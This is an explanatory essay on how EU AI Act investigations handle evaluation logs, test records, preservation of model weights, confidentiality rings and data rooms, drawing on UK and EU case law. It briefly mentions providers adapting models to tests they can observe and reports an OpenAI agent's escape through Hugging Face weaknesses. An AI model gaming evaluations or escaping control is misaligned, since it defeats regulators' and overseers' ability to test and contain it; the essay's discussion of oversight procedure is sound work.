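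Uuk welcomed the power because a provider that could watch the tests could adapt the model to them. CCIA Europe replied that the power conflicts with the AI Act, which obliges providers of the riskiest models to protect those models against attack. It also said that data protection, cybersecurity or financial regulators may require the same logs. BSA added that without logs a provider cannot verify that the testers used its code or weights only for the stated purpose.

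The industry's objection is much stronger for deep access than for the public interface. A tester who can only send prompts has little chance to steal anything, but one who can reach the weights might copy them. The escape of OpenAI's agent last summer is another reason for caution, which neither association could have known about in April. If the Commission ran a hacking evaluation on a provider's machines with the logs switched off, it would lose one way to notice an escape, so it would need its own monitoring.

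The two sides could resolve much of their disagreement by treating the contents of a session separately from the connection records. Recording prompts and answers would reveal the test. A theft would show up in the records of who connected, when, and how much data left the building, and these reveal very little about the test. Since the Commission may disable logs only as far as necessary, it would have difficulty justifying an order that covered connection records. The controlled evaluation environment that CCIA Europe suggests and the jointly agreed logging protocol that BSA suggests could both work on this basis.

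If the company's logs are switched off during testing, the authority has the only record of the prompts and answers. The company then cannot tell whether the transcripts are complete, or whether the testers dropped runs in which the model behaved well. One solution would be a sealed log, in which the company's system encrypts each exchange as it happens and only an independent person can decrypt it. If the company later disputed the transcripts, that person could compare them with the log. The regulation leaves room for this, because it lets the Commission have logs disabled but does not require it to.

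### What the record must contain

A re-run is a repeat of the test under the same conditions, so the record has to describe those conditions completely.

| What to keep | Why a re-run needs it |
|---|---|
| The exact model version and a hash of its weights | One product name may cover several versions in a year |
| The system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's) and any filters | One added sentence can change whether a model refuses |
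| Sampling settings | A model chooses its words partly at random, and these settings control how much |
| Tools, with version numbers, internet access, and limits on time and attempts | An agent with better tools or more attempts gets further |
| The test items exactly as the model received them | Small changes in wording can change the result |
| Every transcript, including crashed and discarded runs, and the reason for discarding each | The discarded runs may be the ones that help the company |
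| Scoring rules and software, and the person or model that applied them | Scorers may disagree about a half-finished break-in |
| Dates, names of testers, every change to the set-up, and the reason for stopping | They show whether the testers changed the method after seeing results |

A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard program computes from a file. If one weight changes, the hash changes, so an expert who receives a copy years later can recompute the hash to check whether the file is the same. But someone has to compute the hash from the file that is actually running. The Commission can see only the model's answers when it uses the public interface, so it has to rely on the provider to say which model answered unless it inspects the server or obtains a cryptographic proof.

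Even the version number may not be easy to establish. In September the Commission declined to say which versions of the models were available in the EU, according to Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

Suppose the company's expert repeats the test in which the model broke into forty of a hundred practice networks, and this time it breaks into twenty. Some of the gap may be chance, since even an exact repeat rarely gives the same figure. With a full record of the authority's test, the expert might find that the authority's agent had a newer network scanner installed. The two sides could then argue about which scanner a real attacker would use, rather than only accuse each other of a mistake.

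### Does the record reach the file?

No article of the regulation requires the Commission or its experts to keep such a record. Access to the file helps the company only if the documents exist and are in the file. The Commission might also treat raw transcripts and discarded runs as internal documents. It might even try to describe an evaluator's notes as internal panel documents if the evaluator came from the panel, although the evaluator was working for the Commission at the time.

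The rule that protects internal documents has no exception for information that would help the defence, so the company would have to rely on the case law to get it.

The confidentiality rules in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78* could lead to the record being destroyed. Authorities must delete data once they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it, and the regulation extends this duty to outside experts. An expert could finish the report and delete the transcripts in good faith, leaving nothing to check the report against. The better reading is that the Commission needs the data until the last appeal is over. The regulation supports this reading by requiring experts to keep sensitive information available to the Commission. The Commission would be safest collecting the whole record before an expert's contract ends.

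A transcript of a successful hacking test may contain working attack code, and under Article 14 the Commission does not count a digital document as received if it contains malware "or other threats". A company that sent in a transcript of its own re-run could learn partway through its 21 days that its main exhibit did not count as received. The Commission must warn the sender and allow a reasonable time to fix the problem, but the two sides would do better to agree on a safe format before the test.

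### When the model changes or disappears

Suppose the AI Office tests a model in March. The provider updates it in May under the same name, deletes the old version in September, and receives the preliminary findings in December. The provider's experts can now run only the new version, and a good result would prove little about the old one. If they have the transcripts, they can score them again and check whether the testers gave the model hints. But they cannot test how the old version would have performed with fewer attempts or different instructions, so they cannot make the kind of criticism that made UPS's economists so effective.

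A company that deleted the model while it knew about the investigation would have little chance of persuading a court that the authority had damaged its defence. The case is harder when the provider acted at the Commission's request. Cornelißen reports that the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said in September that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". The Commission can also ask a provider to reduce a model's risks, which may mean retraining it. A provider that complied promptly could overwrite evidence it needed for its defence. Any such request should therefore tell the provider to keep a copy of the earlier version, even though nobody may use it commercially.

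Nothing in Articles 91 and 92 of the EU AI Act or the procedural regulation expressly requires a company to preserve a model. The Commission might make preservation a condition of an access decision, though a company could object that keeping a file is not the same as giving access to it. UK competition law is clearer, because it bars anyone who knows or suspects that the CMA is investigating from destroying relevant documents. In the US, destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime, and private parties must also preserve evidence for a lawsuit. In New York Times v OpenAI, that duty led to long disputes over preserving user conversations.

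A model with a trillion weights takes up one or two terabytes, about as much as an ordinary external hard drive holds, so storing a copy is easy. Deciding who should hold it is harder. Leaving the weights with the provider, which already guards them, creates no new risk of theft. A hash would expose any substitution, but the provider could still delete the weights. A copy at the Commission would survive that deletion, but it would give thieves a second place to attack.

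A deposit with a third party could avoid both problems. Software companies already do this with source code, leaving it with a neutral firm that releases it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt. The provider would deposit an encrypted copy of its weights, and a court or another agreed person would hold the key. The third party could then neither read nor run the model, and the provider could not delete the deposited copy. If either side wanted a re-run, the parties would decrypt the copy, check its hash and run it under supervision on suitable machines, probably the provider's own.

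The deposit would have to include the original serving software, filters and system prompt as well as the weights. An old model may not run properly without that software, and its answers to customers also depended on the filters and system prompt. The same applies to models whose weights are public, because anyone can keep a copy of the weights, but perhaps nobody kept the settings of the hosted version that the authority tested.

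## Redacted documents and confidentiality rings

Much of the file in an AI case will come from firms other than the accused company, some of them its competitors, and they will want to keep parts of it secret. The Commission can give the company redacted copies, or it can set up a confidentiality ring, in which a few outside advisers see the complete documents and promise not to pass them on. Redaction takes a lot of time and can hide a fact the company needs to answer. A confidentiality ring is faster, but it excludes the company's own engineers, who know the model best.

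### How a firm claims confidentiality

Claims of confidentiality come from the firm that supplied the document. Under Article 9 of the European Commission's procedural regulation, the Commission may require the firm to mark the passages it considers secret and name the people it wants to keep them from. The Commission may then set a deadline for the firm to justify each claim, supply a redacted version and briefly describe each redacted passage. If the firm does not comply, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential.

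The regulation does not define a business secret, so the Commission will probably borrow the test from its competition cases. *New European Commission Guidelines Facilitate Access To Antitrust Files* (2019), from the law firm Van Bael & Bellis, lists three conditions: few people know the information, disclosure could cause serious harm, and the interest in secrecy objectively deserves protection. A developer's list of prompts that get past its safety filter would almost certainly qualify. An email in which a manager admits skipping a safety test probably would not, because EU courts do not protect a company's interest in hiding its own breach. A firm cannot claim confidentiality for an entire document or section.

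The European Union's *Access to the case file and protection of confidential information* (2019), a note to the OECD, explains that the Commission presumes sales figures, market shares and similar data are no longer confidential after five years. The UK's CMA usually draws the line for financial data at two years. Five years is a long time in AI, and the duties on providers of general-purpose models only began to apply in August 2025, so the EU presumption will not cover documents about compliance with them until August 2030. Until then, an accused company would have to argue case by case that, for example, a rival's test method for a retired model has lost its commercial value.

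The Commission may have to disclose even a genuine secret if it needs the secret to prove the infringement, or if the secret could clear the accused company. It first tells the supplier what it intends to disclose and allows a week for objections. If the supplier objects, the Commission may issue a reasoned decision that sets a disclosure date at least one week later.

That second week gives the supplier time to go to court. In competition cases, a supplier can immediately challenge a decision to disclose its secrets, while an accused company that fails to get a document can complain only when it appeals the final decision. The difference is understandable, because a disclosure, unlike a fine, cannot be undone years later. EU courts would probably treat AI cases the same way.

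### What redaction costs

If a file contains 1,000 documents from other firms and each needs ten redactions, someone has to justify and describe 10,000 passages. At five minutes each, that is more than 800 hours, or about five months' work for one lawyer. The Commission then has to check the claims, and the accused company may dispute some of them.

Case files can be very large. *Consultation on updates to the CMA's general guidance on transparency and disclosure* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, describes a UK merger case in which officials insisted on extra search terms, and the company then had to review around 50,000 documents to answer one information request. An AI developer's incident reports, test logs and internal messages could easily add up to as many.

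The European Commission tries to save some of this work in competition cases with an online platform called eConfidentiality, where it settles confidentiality claims with the suppliers. The suppliers submit a final redacted version only after the Commission has provisionally accepted their claims, so they do not have to redact the same document twice.

Redaction can also hide the information that makes a document useful. Authorities often replace an exact figure with a range, and the CMA's *Transparency and disclosure* gives standard ranges for market shares, so a share of 43 percent becomes "[40–50] per cent". If an authority used the same ranges for safety tests, a company whose model resisted 41 percent of attacks would fall into the same range as a rival whose model resisted 49 percent. The company could not tell that it had done worse, or by how much.

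### Voluntary rings

In competition cases, the European Commission has used confidentiality rings, in which the company that wants the documents and the firm that supplied them agree on who may read them and how they may be used. The Commission helps with the negotiations and decides whether a ring suits the case. According to its *Data rooms and confidentiality rings*, rings remove or reduce the need for redacted versions.

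Members of a confidentiality ring sign an agreement based on a Commission template. The accused company gives up its right to get the same documents from the Commission, and the members must destroy their copies after a set time. If a lawyer breaks the agreement, the Commission can report them to the bar association and recommend disciplinary action. The template also frees the Commission from liability for leaks by members.

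A supplier can block a voluntary confidentiality ring by refusing to negotiate. That would be a serious weakness in an AI case, because a developer has little reason to let a competitor's advisers read about its safeguards.

In the UK, the CMA decides whether to set up a ring. It updated its guidance in 2026, after consulting on a draft in April and May. Ring members are generally outside lawyers or economists. They sign binding undertakings on how they will use the information, and they may not share it with their client unless the CMA agrees. The advisers are responsible for checking that their professional rules allow them to work on those terms. The CMA weighs the benefits of a ring against the cost of running it and the risk of leaks. When a decision on disclosure is finely balanced, it considers in particular whether due process requires disclosure.

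Freshfields wanted the CMA to tell firms exactly which information it would pass to the consultants it hires and why, and to use blanket notices only in exceptional cases. The final guidance confirms that the CMA may share information with consultants but does not say what the notices must contain. The same concern could arise in an AI case if the CMA hired a testing firm that also worked for other developers.

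### The compulsory ring for AI cases

The AI regulation does not need the supplier's agreement to set up a ring. Under Article 8, the ring would work as follows.

1. The company asks for access and sends the Commission the names of a limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts.
2. The Commission issues a decision with the terms of disclosure. It sets how long access lasts and whether the advisers read the documents electronically or at the Commission's premises.
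3. The advisers accept the terms. They may not reveal the documents or their content to anyone who has not signed, including their client.
4. The advisers read the file without redactions. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission may withhold or redact a document because the likely harm to its supplier outweighs its importance for the defence.
5. Within one week of getting access, the advisers may ask for a redacted version of a further document to show their client, or for more outside advisers to join the ring. The Commission may agree only exceptionally, if this is indispensable for the right to be heard.
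6. If the Commission finds the request justified, it asks the supplier to consent. If the supplier refuses, the Commission sets the terms for that document by decision.
7. If an adviser takes a job with the accused company or a competitor during the investigation or in the following three years, the adviser and the accused company must tell the Commission. The adviser must also assure the Commission that they no longer have access to the secret documents and will stay silent about them.

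The advisers may use the documents only in the same case or in related proceedings under the AI Act. A lawyer who found something in the file that would help the company defend a copyright claim could not use it for that purpose.

In ordinary antitrust cases, the company receives an index of the whole file, along with redacted versions or summaries of the secret documents. The AI regulation entitles it only to redacted copies of the documents mentioned in the preliminary findings and does not require an index. A developer's managers might therefore never learn that the file contains a report on a similar incident at a rival, unless their advisers make a successful request in the first week.

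The advisers are not guaranteed access to the whole file either. Article 8(11) lets the Commission give them redacted copies of some or all documents instead, to avoid disproportionate delay or administrative burden. Advisers who received only redacted copies might also be unable to use the procedure for requesting more, because it applies to people with access under the terms of disclosure. The Commission would take a considerable risk by redacting a document that could help the defence.

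The regulation sets no penalty for an adviser who leaks. A bar association can discipline a lawyer, but a machine-learning consultant usually has no professional body that can do the same. The fines in Article 101 of the AI Act apply to providers, not to the experts they hire. In the UK, anyone who unlawfully passes on information from a CMA case commits a criminal offence. The Commission could partly fill the gap by requiring experts to accept contractual penalties, although a supplier whose secrets leaked would probably still have to sue.

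### Where the rules came from

The Commission took most of this design from its rules for large online companies. The Digital Markets Act restricts how the biggest platforms treat their business users and competitors, and the Digital Services Act deals with illegal content and other risks on online services. Both laws, from 2022, give an accused company access to the file under "negotiated disclosure", with the Commission setting the terms if the parties disagree. Procedural rules from 2023 let named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts see the unredacted file, and the AI regulation follows those rules closely.

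The same design may soon cover many AI products as well as the models behind them. In July 2026 the EU gave the Commission exclusive power over AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines, and over systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75d* again provides for negotiated disclosure. On 12 October the Commission published draft procedural rules for these cases. Operators would see the file only through outside advisers, according to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026). The consultation closed on 9 November, and the Commission planned to adopt the rules before the end of the year.

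A company such as Google could face one case about a model and another about a search feature that uses it. Because ring members may use documents in related proceedings under the AI Act, the same advisers could probably use evidence from the first case in the second.

The Commission is also reviewing Regulation 1/2003, the main procedural law for EU antitrust cases. In its 2024 evaluation of the regulation, it treated access to the file as a burden on everyone involved. If the revised regulation used the newer design, antitrust defendants would probably get faster access through their lawyers but see less of the file themselves.

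### Can a dispute outlast the deadline?

The company has at least 21 days to answer, up from 14 in the March 2026 draft that Digital Watch described. No rule pauses this period while the two sides argue about a document.

Suppose a document from a rival developer describes a safety test similar to the one the accused company failed. The preliminary findings do not mention the document, so only the outside advisers can see it. They want the company's engineers to read a redacted version. The rival refuses because it considers the whole account secret, so the Commission has to overrule its confidentiality claim. The following timetable assumes that the Commission takes no longer than it must and everyone else uses the full time allowed.

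| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 (Monday) | The company receives the preliminary findings and its advisers get access to the file |
| 7 | The advisers ask for a version to show the engineers, and the Commission tells the rival that it intends to disclose one |
| 14 | The rival objects, and the Commission issues its decision the same day |
| 21 | The engineers may see the document, and the company's answer is due |

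The engineers would get the document on the day of the deadline, when it would be almost useless to them.

If the advisers get access after *a* days and take *r* days to make their request, and the Commission takes *c* days to make its decisions, the engineers see the document on day *a* + *r* + *c* + 14. The engineers have time before a 21-day deadline only if *a* + *r* + *c* is less than seven.

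A company's engineers will rarely see the document before the company's answer is due. The Commission has to approve the terms of disclosure before anyone can read the file, and it will want time to consider a disputed secret. If the advisers get access after five days, use their full week and then wait ten days for the Commission's decisions, the engineers see the document on day 36, 15 days after the answer was due.

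The dispute could also be shorter if a rival agrees at once, or if the Commission sets the terms by decision under Article 8(9), which has no minimum waiting period. But the rival could ask the EU's General Court to suspend the disclosure, and that could take months.

The company must request any extension before the deadline and give reasons. The Commission must consider whether those reasons are substantial and whether the extension would harm the investigation. In the slower example, a two-week extension would move the deadline to day 35, one day before the engineers could see the document. A four-week extension would leave them 13 days to answer. An extension therefore helps only if it outlasts the dispute by enough time for the company to use what it learns.

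The Commission may ignore information that arrives late, and the company has no right to an extension. But if the Commission refuses one and the document might have helped the defence, a court could annul the decision. A few more weeks would seldom do any harm in a case that can run for years. The simplest solution would be to count the 21 days from the day the advisers get access. The regulation allows this because it sets 21 days only as a minimum.

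The company can also save time by choosing its advisers and proposing terms once the Commission opens proceedings, before the preliminary findings arrive. The advisers should read the documents from rivals and victims first, because those are most likely to require a request. If a dispute is still open on day 21, the company should answer on time, name the missing document (as UPS failed to do) and ask to add to its answer later.

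### Infederation v Google

A ring is of little use if the company cannot find an expert to join it. This happened in an English case about Google's search algorithms. Infederation, a small British company that ran the price-comparison site Foundem, sued in 2012, claiming that Google had unlawfully pushed the site down its search results. By 2019 the case had three rings, one inside another.

| Ring | Members on Foundem's side | Documents |
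|---|---|---|
| Outer | The founders, Mr and Mrs Raff, as well as outside advisers | Ordinary confidential documents |
| "Legal eyes only" | Outside lawyers and economists | 127 of the roughly 1,000 documents that Google had disclosed |
| Innermost | Ten named outside lawyers | Six documents in Google's evidence, two of them versions of the same one |

The 127 documents were what remained after Foundem had objected to Google's restrictions and Google had relaxed some of them.

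Google asked the court to dismiss a large part of the claim without a trial. In support, it submitted statements from two of its engineers about how the algorithms worked, and one statement relied on the six most secret documents. Foundem's lawyers could read these documents but needed technical help to assess them, and the Raffs, who understood the technology, could not see them.

Foundem therefore asked the court to admit an expert, Philipp Klöckner, to both inner rings. He was a Berlin consultant who advised companies on how to rise in search results. Google argued that nobody in his line of work could avoid using what they learned in the rings, even unconsciously, and that he could then help clients manipulate its rankings. It did not accuse him of planning to break his word. It also pointed to his 4 percent stake in a German price-comparison company that had complained about Google to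 the Commission.

Foundem replied that every other suitable candidate had refused to work against Google, because people in the industry depended on a good relationship with the company. Even academics had refused, it said. Google suggested two experts it would not object to, but a party does not have to let its opponent choose its expert.

In *Infederation Limited v Google LLC* (2020), the judge, Roth, accepted that Google had good reason to protect the documents, but he made it choose between letting Klöckner into both inner rings and no longer relying on the parts of its evidence that needed the secret material. If Google dropped those parts, it could not replace them with new evidence without the court's permission. If it admitted Klöckner, he would have to sign an undertaking and, because he lived in Germany, accept the authority of the English courts. Pizzey, a lawyer at Latham & Watkins,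 called this approach somewhat novel.

An AI authority could offer a rival developer a similar choice. If the rival will not let the defence's expert examine a secret safety report, the authority would not use the report against the accused company. This works only for incriminating evidence, because leaving out a report that might help the company would remove part of its defence. Roth recognised a similar problem with Google's other restricted documents, which might have put its arguments in a different light. Klöckner would therefore see those documents as well if Google kept relying on the engineers' technical evidence.

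Finding experts may be even harder in AI cases. Many people who can assess a model depend on developers for research access, contracts or their next job. An academic who helped a complainant sue a developer might lose all of these. An accused developer would find experts more easily, but those who joined its confidentiality ring might then have trouble getting work from the AI Office, because the Commission looks at its evaluators' recent contracts with providers. So few people are qualified that the two sides could soon run out of experts.

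Roth also wrote that companies in competition cases increasingly made excessive confidentiality claims and dropped them only after protests, which wasted time and money. A client decides whether to claim confidentiality, but he thought its solicitors should question the claim if they had reason to believe it went too far. The AI regulation lets the Commission demand a justification for each redaction, and the Commission should probably do so before the 21 days begin.

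### Keeping the client out

English judges disagree about whether a party should ever have to fight a case over documents that only its advisers have seen. In TQ Delta v Zyxel, a 2018 patent case, Mr Justice Henry Carr ruled that a separate tier of documents for outside advisers only was "wrong in principle". It let one side bar the other's employees from any document it chose, without justifying the restriction for that document, and the excluded side then had to apply to the court for access. Carr considered this incompatible with a fair hearing and with solicitors' duty to tell their clients all the relevant information they have.

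He allowed exceptions. The parties could agree to such a tier, and a court could limit access to particular documents of minor relevance if disclosing them would do damage. In exceptional cases it might also restrict more important documents, at least before trial. But each side normally had to be able to see the relevant parts of the key documents and discuss them with its lawyers.

Under the AI regulation, the Commission's confidentiality ring by default bars everyone at the company from seeing documents outside the preliminary findings, and the advisers have a week to argue for an exception. Carr objected to almost exactly this arrangement and treated excluding the client as exceptional. The client does get a redacted copy of the documents that the findings mention.

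Roth replied in *Infederation* that such arrangements had worked. Several patent and competition cases had kept some evidence within a ring of lawyers and experts up to the final hearing. One concerned licence fees for mobile phone patents, and the evidence included secret contracts with companies outside the case. In others, TV and satellite companies challenged decisions of the UK communications regulator, and without rings each would have seen its competitors' secrets. Roth did not think properly limited rings had stopped lawyers from getting instructions from their clients, but he said rings must remain exceptional, be as narrow as possible and face careful scrutiny by the court.

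He has the better argument about prices and contract terms, because a company's outside economist can usually assess a rival's prices without asking the sales department. Technical evidence in an AI case can be harder to assess without the company's engineers. An outside expert might read that a rival's filter stops nearly all attempts to get help with a cyberattack, and conclude that the accused company could have done the same. One of the company's engineers might see immediately that the filter would not work with its model, or know that the company had tried it and it had blocked thousands of harmless requests. But an engineer who saw the evidence could also copy the rival's filter.

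US courts have dealt with a similar problem for decades, mostly in disputes over in-house lawyers' access to evidence. Under Rule 26(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can issue a protective order that limits who may see secret evidence and what they may do with it. The U.S. Department of Justice (2005), for example, requested one in its antitrust case against the National Association of Realtors. People usually have to sign an agreement before they see the evidence, and a judge can punish anyone who breaks the order.

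Since a 1984 appeal court ruling involving U.S. Steel, judges have generally decided whether a party's in-house lawyers may see confidential documents by asking whether they take part in competitive decisions, such as those on prices or product design, rather than excluding them merely because they work for the party. In 2015 the judge in the Federal Trade Commission's case against the food distributors Sysco and US Foods gave in-house lawyers access on strict conditions. A year later, in a hospital merger case in Illinois, another judge kept in-house lawyers from seeing the most sensitive documents, partly because people cannot reliably separate what they have learned from the rest of their work. In cases before the Federal Trade Commission's own judges, a standard order gives access only to outside lawyers and experts.

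The American test would admit some of an AI company's lawyers to a confidentiality ring, but not one who sits on the committee that approves new models. It would exclude nearly every useful engineer, because they design the company's next products. In a 1989 case between the drug company Roussel Uclaf and ICI, an English patent judge was more flexible. He admitted two patent attorneys from Roussel's staff after they gave stronger undertakings, and the Court of Appeal agreed.

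The AI regulation leaves no obvious room for such a compromise because it gives access only to outsiders. The advisers can still ask for a version that the engineers may read. A useful version might state that another provider checks each answer with a second model before the user sees it, and that this check stopped more than 90 percent of attacks in a named category. The engineers could then explain why the method would or would not suit their own model, without learning how the rival trained its filter.

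The advisers can also ask the engineers general questions without showing them the confidential material. But if an expert asks whether a particular filter design would slow the model down, the engineers will guess that the question came from that material.

### The complaint that access is too wide

Firms whose documents are in the file are more likely to think that the regulation lets in too many people. If a rival answered the Commission's questions about its safeguards, a competitor's lawyers, economists and technical consultants could be allowed to read the entire answer. The trade associations BSA and CCIA Europe had already warned about leaks through the Commission's evaluators. Members of a ring are a greater worry, because the competitor chooses and pays them.

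The regulation also gives the rival that supplied the information less chance to object than Google had. The accused company sends its advisers' names to the Commission, and no article requires the Commission to show them to the rival. The ban on employees covers the accused company's staff but not people who work for another developer. The Commission is unlikely to accept an engineer from a third AI company, but an independent consultant who advises several developers could easily qualify. The rule about later jobs requires only notice and assurances, so a consultant could read about one company's safeguards and go to work for its competitor the following month.

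A firm that hands over documents voluntarily is in an even weaker position, because Article 9(2) treats it as having agreed that the Commission may grant access to them. Hugging Face might therefore prefer to wait for a formal request before describing the weaknesses that let OpenAI's agent in. Investigations would move more slowly, and the Commission might never learn some of what victims would have volunteered.

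The Commission could reduce these risks without withholding documents from the defence. It could tell suppliers who will read their secrets and give them two days to object to any of these people. The terms of disclosure could also bar technical experts from working on competing safeguards for a year. Some experts would refuse to join on that condition, so it would make sense only for the few documents that describe how a safeguard works. The Commission could also require experts to read those documents in a supervised room at its premises, while sending them the rest of the file electronically.

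## Data rooms

A data room is the stricter alternative to a confidentiality ring, whose members can usually work on the documents in their own offices. In a data room, the documents stay with the authority, the advisers use the authority's computers, and an official must read anything they write before it leaves. Merger and cartel authorities mostly use data rooms for prices, costs and sales figures. The AI regulation lets the Commission require advisers to read a file at its premises but has no rules for running the room, so the AI Office would probably borrow rules from competition cases.

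### How the Commission runs a data room

The Commission has published a best-practice guide, standard data room rules and a standard non-disclosure agreement. Other countries use them as a model. The *Tabel de concordanță* (2026) from Moldova's competition authority, Consiliul Concurenței, sets all three texts beside draft Moldovan rules that follow them closely.

The European Commission describes data rooms as an exceptional tool. It may open one on its own initiative or at the company's request, after the statement of objections and normally before the oral hearing. It usually does so because nobody could produce a useful redacted version in time. Most rooms have held figures on which the statement of objections relies, and a few have held documents such as rivals' internal strategy papers. The European Union's note to the OECD also recommends rooms for extremely large files, because advisers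 can pick out what they need before anyone redacts the rest.

Some authorities open data rooms earlier. In a 2023 Belgian merger case, the retailer Colruyt objected to letting advisers of the food company What's Cooking? see its confidential information. According to Lexgo's *Belgian Competition Authority confirms use of data rooms in merger cases*, the official who decided the dispute approved the data room and held that it could open before the authority had filed a draft decision.

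In the EU, the company nominates a fixed number of outside economists, lawyers or both, depending on whether the room holds figures or documents. The firms that supplied the data see the names before anyone enters and can point out conflicts of interest. The AI regulation does not guarantee them this opportunity. If the firms fear retaliation, the Commission can disguise the data by changing the currency, removing country names or translating every document into one language. A lawyer for these firms may visit the room to check the safeguards.

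The advisers work on secure computers with a word processor, a spreadsheet and statistical software. They can open the data but not alter the original files. The room should also contain any code the Commission used that the defence needs, so the advisers can check how the Commission collected, cleaned and analysed the data, and reproduce its results. The software keeps a log of everything they do, and they may not interfere with it.

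Advisers in the data room may not contact anyone outside it. Officials supervise the room at all times, may search advisers as they enter and leave, and accompany anyone who takes a break. The standard hours are nine to six, but the rules leave the number of days to be filled in for each case.

| Item | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| Advisers' own code and papers | They may come in but not go out, and they must be destroyed at the end |
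| Phones, laptops and memory sticks | They stay in a locker until the advisers leave |
| Notes and printouts made in the room | Advisers use numbered sheets, which officials may read at any time and which never leave |
| Data room report | The Commission checks it for secrets and then sends it to the client |
| Confidential version of the report | It goes into the Commission's file, and the client never sees it |

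The advisers can tell their client what they learned in the room only through the report. They must write it there, document every calculation so that the Commission can repeat it, and make sure it reveals no secrets, even by implication. They may also write a confidential version to show the Commission the full figures behind their conclusions.

Before its advisers enter the data room, the client agrees to give up its right to hear everything they know. The agreement covers their opinions as well as the data, and lawyer's privilege does not protect their report. An economist who concludes that the data prove the Commission right therefore cannot warn the client in private, and would have to put the warning in a report that the Commission reads first.

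If one adviser breaks a rule, the whole team must leave. The Commission and the firms that supplied the data can also sue for damages.

### One changed assumption

Data rooms suit economic evidence because the company seldom needs to know any particular price, only whether the authority's conclusion holds under a reasonable change of method. The Commission's economists have to choose assumptions and variables, and those choices can decide the outcome, as Wolters Kluwer's *Economic evidence and analysis at the early stages of EU merger control* points out.

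Suppose that four companies sell cement in a region called Centre and two of them want to merge. The authority suspects that prices are higher where fewer companies compete. It collects invoices from every producer and calculates the average price in five regions. (All the figures are invented.)

| Region | Sellers | Average price per tonne |
|---|---|---|
| Island | 2 | €120 |
| North | 3 | €104 |
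| Centre | 4 | €101 |
| South | 5 | €96 |
| Coast | 6 | €94 |

The authority then runs a regression, which finds the straight line that fits these points best. The average number of sellers is four, so the slope of the line is the sum of (sellers − 4) × price, divided by the sum of (sellers − 4)². That is −60 ÷ 10 = −6, so each additional seller lowers the price by €6:

price = 127 − 6 × sellers

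The line gives a price of €103 with four sellers and €109 with three. The authority therefore predicts that the merger will raise prices by 6 ÷ 103, or 5.8 percent. It treats any increase above 5 percent as a concern.

The company's managers see the 5.8 percent and a description of the method. In the data room, their economist sees that the price on Island is far above the others. All cement sold there arrives by ferry, which costs €15 a tonne according to a public tariff that she has brought in on paper. The authority assumed that the regions differ only in their number of sellers, so its model treats the cost of the ferry as an effect of weak competition. She subtracts €15 from the Island price, leaves everything else alone and runs the regression again:

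price = 112 − 3 × sellers

The price now rises 3 percent, from €100 to €103, which is below the level of concern. The next step is to decide what she can tell her client.

| Figure | May it leave? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted rises of 5.8 and 3 percent | Yes | They do not reveal anyone's price |
| The €15 deduction for the ferry | Yes | The tariff is public, and the client needs to defend the deduction |
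| The new slope of €3 | No | Together with the 3 percent it gives away the average price, because 3 ÷ 0.03 = 100 |
| The average price on Island | No | If the client is one of the two sellers there, it can work out the other's price from its own |
| The other regional averages | No | They combine rivals' confidential prices |

The client can now argue that the authority mistook a transport cost for market power. The authority can repeat the calculation from the economist's documentation, and it may reply that the producers pay much less than the public tariff. A real model would use thousands of invoices and more variables. Checking the report for secrets would also take longer, because someone could combine several results that are harmless on their own to reveal one.

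A data room would also work for some AI evidence. If an authority claimed that a developer's model resisted fewer attacks than the industry average, an adviser could recalculate the average without a rival that had used an easier test and report how much it changed. The developer would not learn any rival's score. A data room helps much less when the secret is a design, such as a rival's safety filter, that the developer's own engineers would need to assess.

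### BMI Healthcare v Competition Commission

A data room can satisfy every concern about secrecy and still be useless to the defence, as happened in *BMI Healthcare Limited v Competition Commission* (2013), a Competition Appeal Tribunal case. The Competition Commission, a British authority whose work passed to the CMA in 2014, was investigating private hospitals. It had provisionally concluded that three groups, BMI, HCA and Spire, had market power over the prices insurers paid, and it could order them to sell hospitals.

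Its evidence included an analysis of what hospitals charged insurers between 2007 and 2011, based on individual patients' invoices, and another of how hospitals and insurers negotiated. The published report left out large parts of both because they contained other companies' secrets. One paragraph read "In relation to individual PMIs" (private medical insurers), followed by a blank.

The Competition Commission put the missing material in a room at its London offices and imposed these restrictions:

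- The room was open from nine to five on 9 and 10 September 2013.
- Each hospital group could send three advisers, who had two laptops without internet access.
- The advisers could bring in only a two-page work plan.
- They had to keep conversations brief and quiet, and there was no separate room for discussions.
- They could not discuss the data with anyone outside their own team.
- Each team could take out one set of notes of up to 20 pages, containing only its own client's data and information derived from that data or from public sources.
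- For three years the advisers could not work on price negotiations between hospitals and insurers.

The rule on notes made little sense, because the advisers could see their own client's data at the office. All three teams wrote other companies' data into their notes anyway. BMI's advisers wrote at the top of theirs that they had found evidence undermining the case against their client. Officials blacked out a great deal and treated each deletion as a request for further disclosure. They later agreed to release some of the material to a confidentiality ring, but decided that the rest was too sensitive to leave the room and did not offer to reopen it.

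BMI went to the tribunal on 17 September, and HCA and Spire joined the case. The tribunal heard them on 30 September and gave judgment two days later. It accepted that the data were extremely sensitive and that the Competition Commission was entitled to use a data room. But it ruled that the conditions inside were unfair and breached the Commission's legal duty to consult.

The judges started from the hospital groups' right to answer. An authority may let only outside advisers see the data, and only in a designated room, as long as the company can still make a worthwhile response. Since advisers cannot take the data back to their offices, they need the means to prepare that response inside the room. BMI's advisers could not make notes on the data that mattered, consult their other papers or talk properly among themselves. They also could not cross-check the figures or ask colleagues outside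 how a point might fit into the rest of the response.

The tribunal also found the two days unreasonably short. It said that, as a rule of thumb, a data room should be open during business hours until the consultation period ends and allow repeated visits, because advisers have to redraft their response several times. The groups' responses were due on 1 October, so by this standard the room should have stayed open for about 17 working days.

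The Competition Commission argued that its emails had turned the rules into a two-stage process, in which advisers could write down anything and then ask for its release. The tribunal found that the emails had not changed the rules. It disapproved of informal changes to signed undertakings because they leave advisers apparently in breach of a formal promise. The Commission also argued that the hospital groups had sued too early. The tribunal disagreed, because the restrictions had made a worthwhile response impossible, and even releasing the notes in full would not have fixed that.

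It did not object to the three-year ban on advising in price negotiations. The advisers knew enough to make good use of the room, and their clients could easily find other people for the negotiations. A ban might be unfair if a company depended on one adviser for both the data room and the negotiations.

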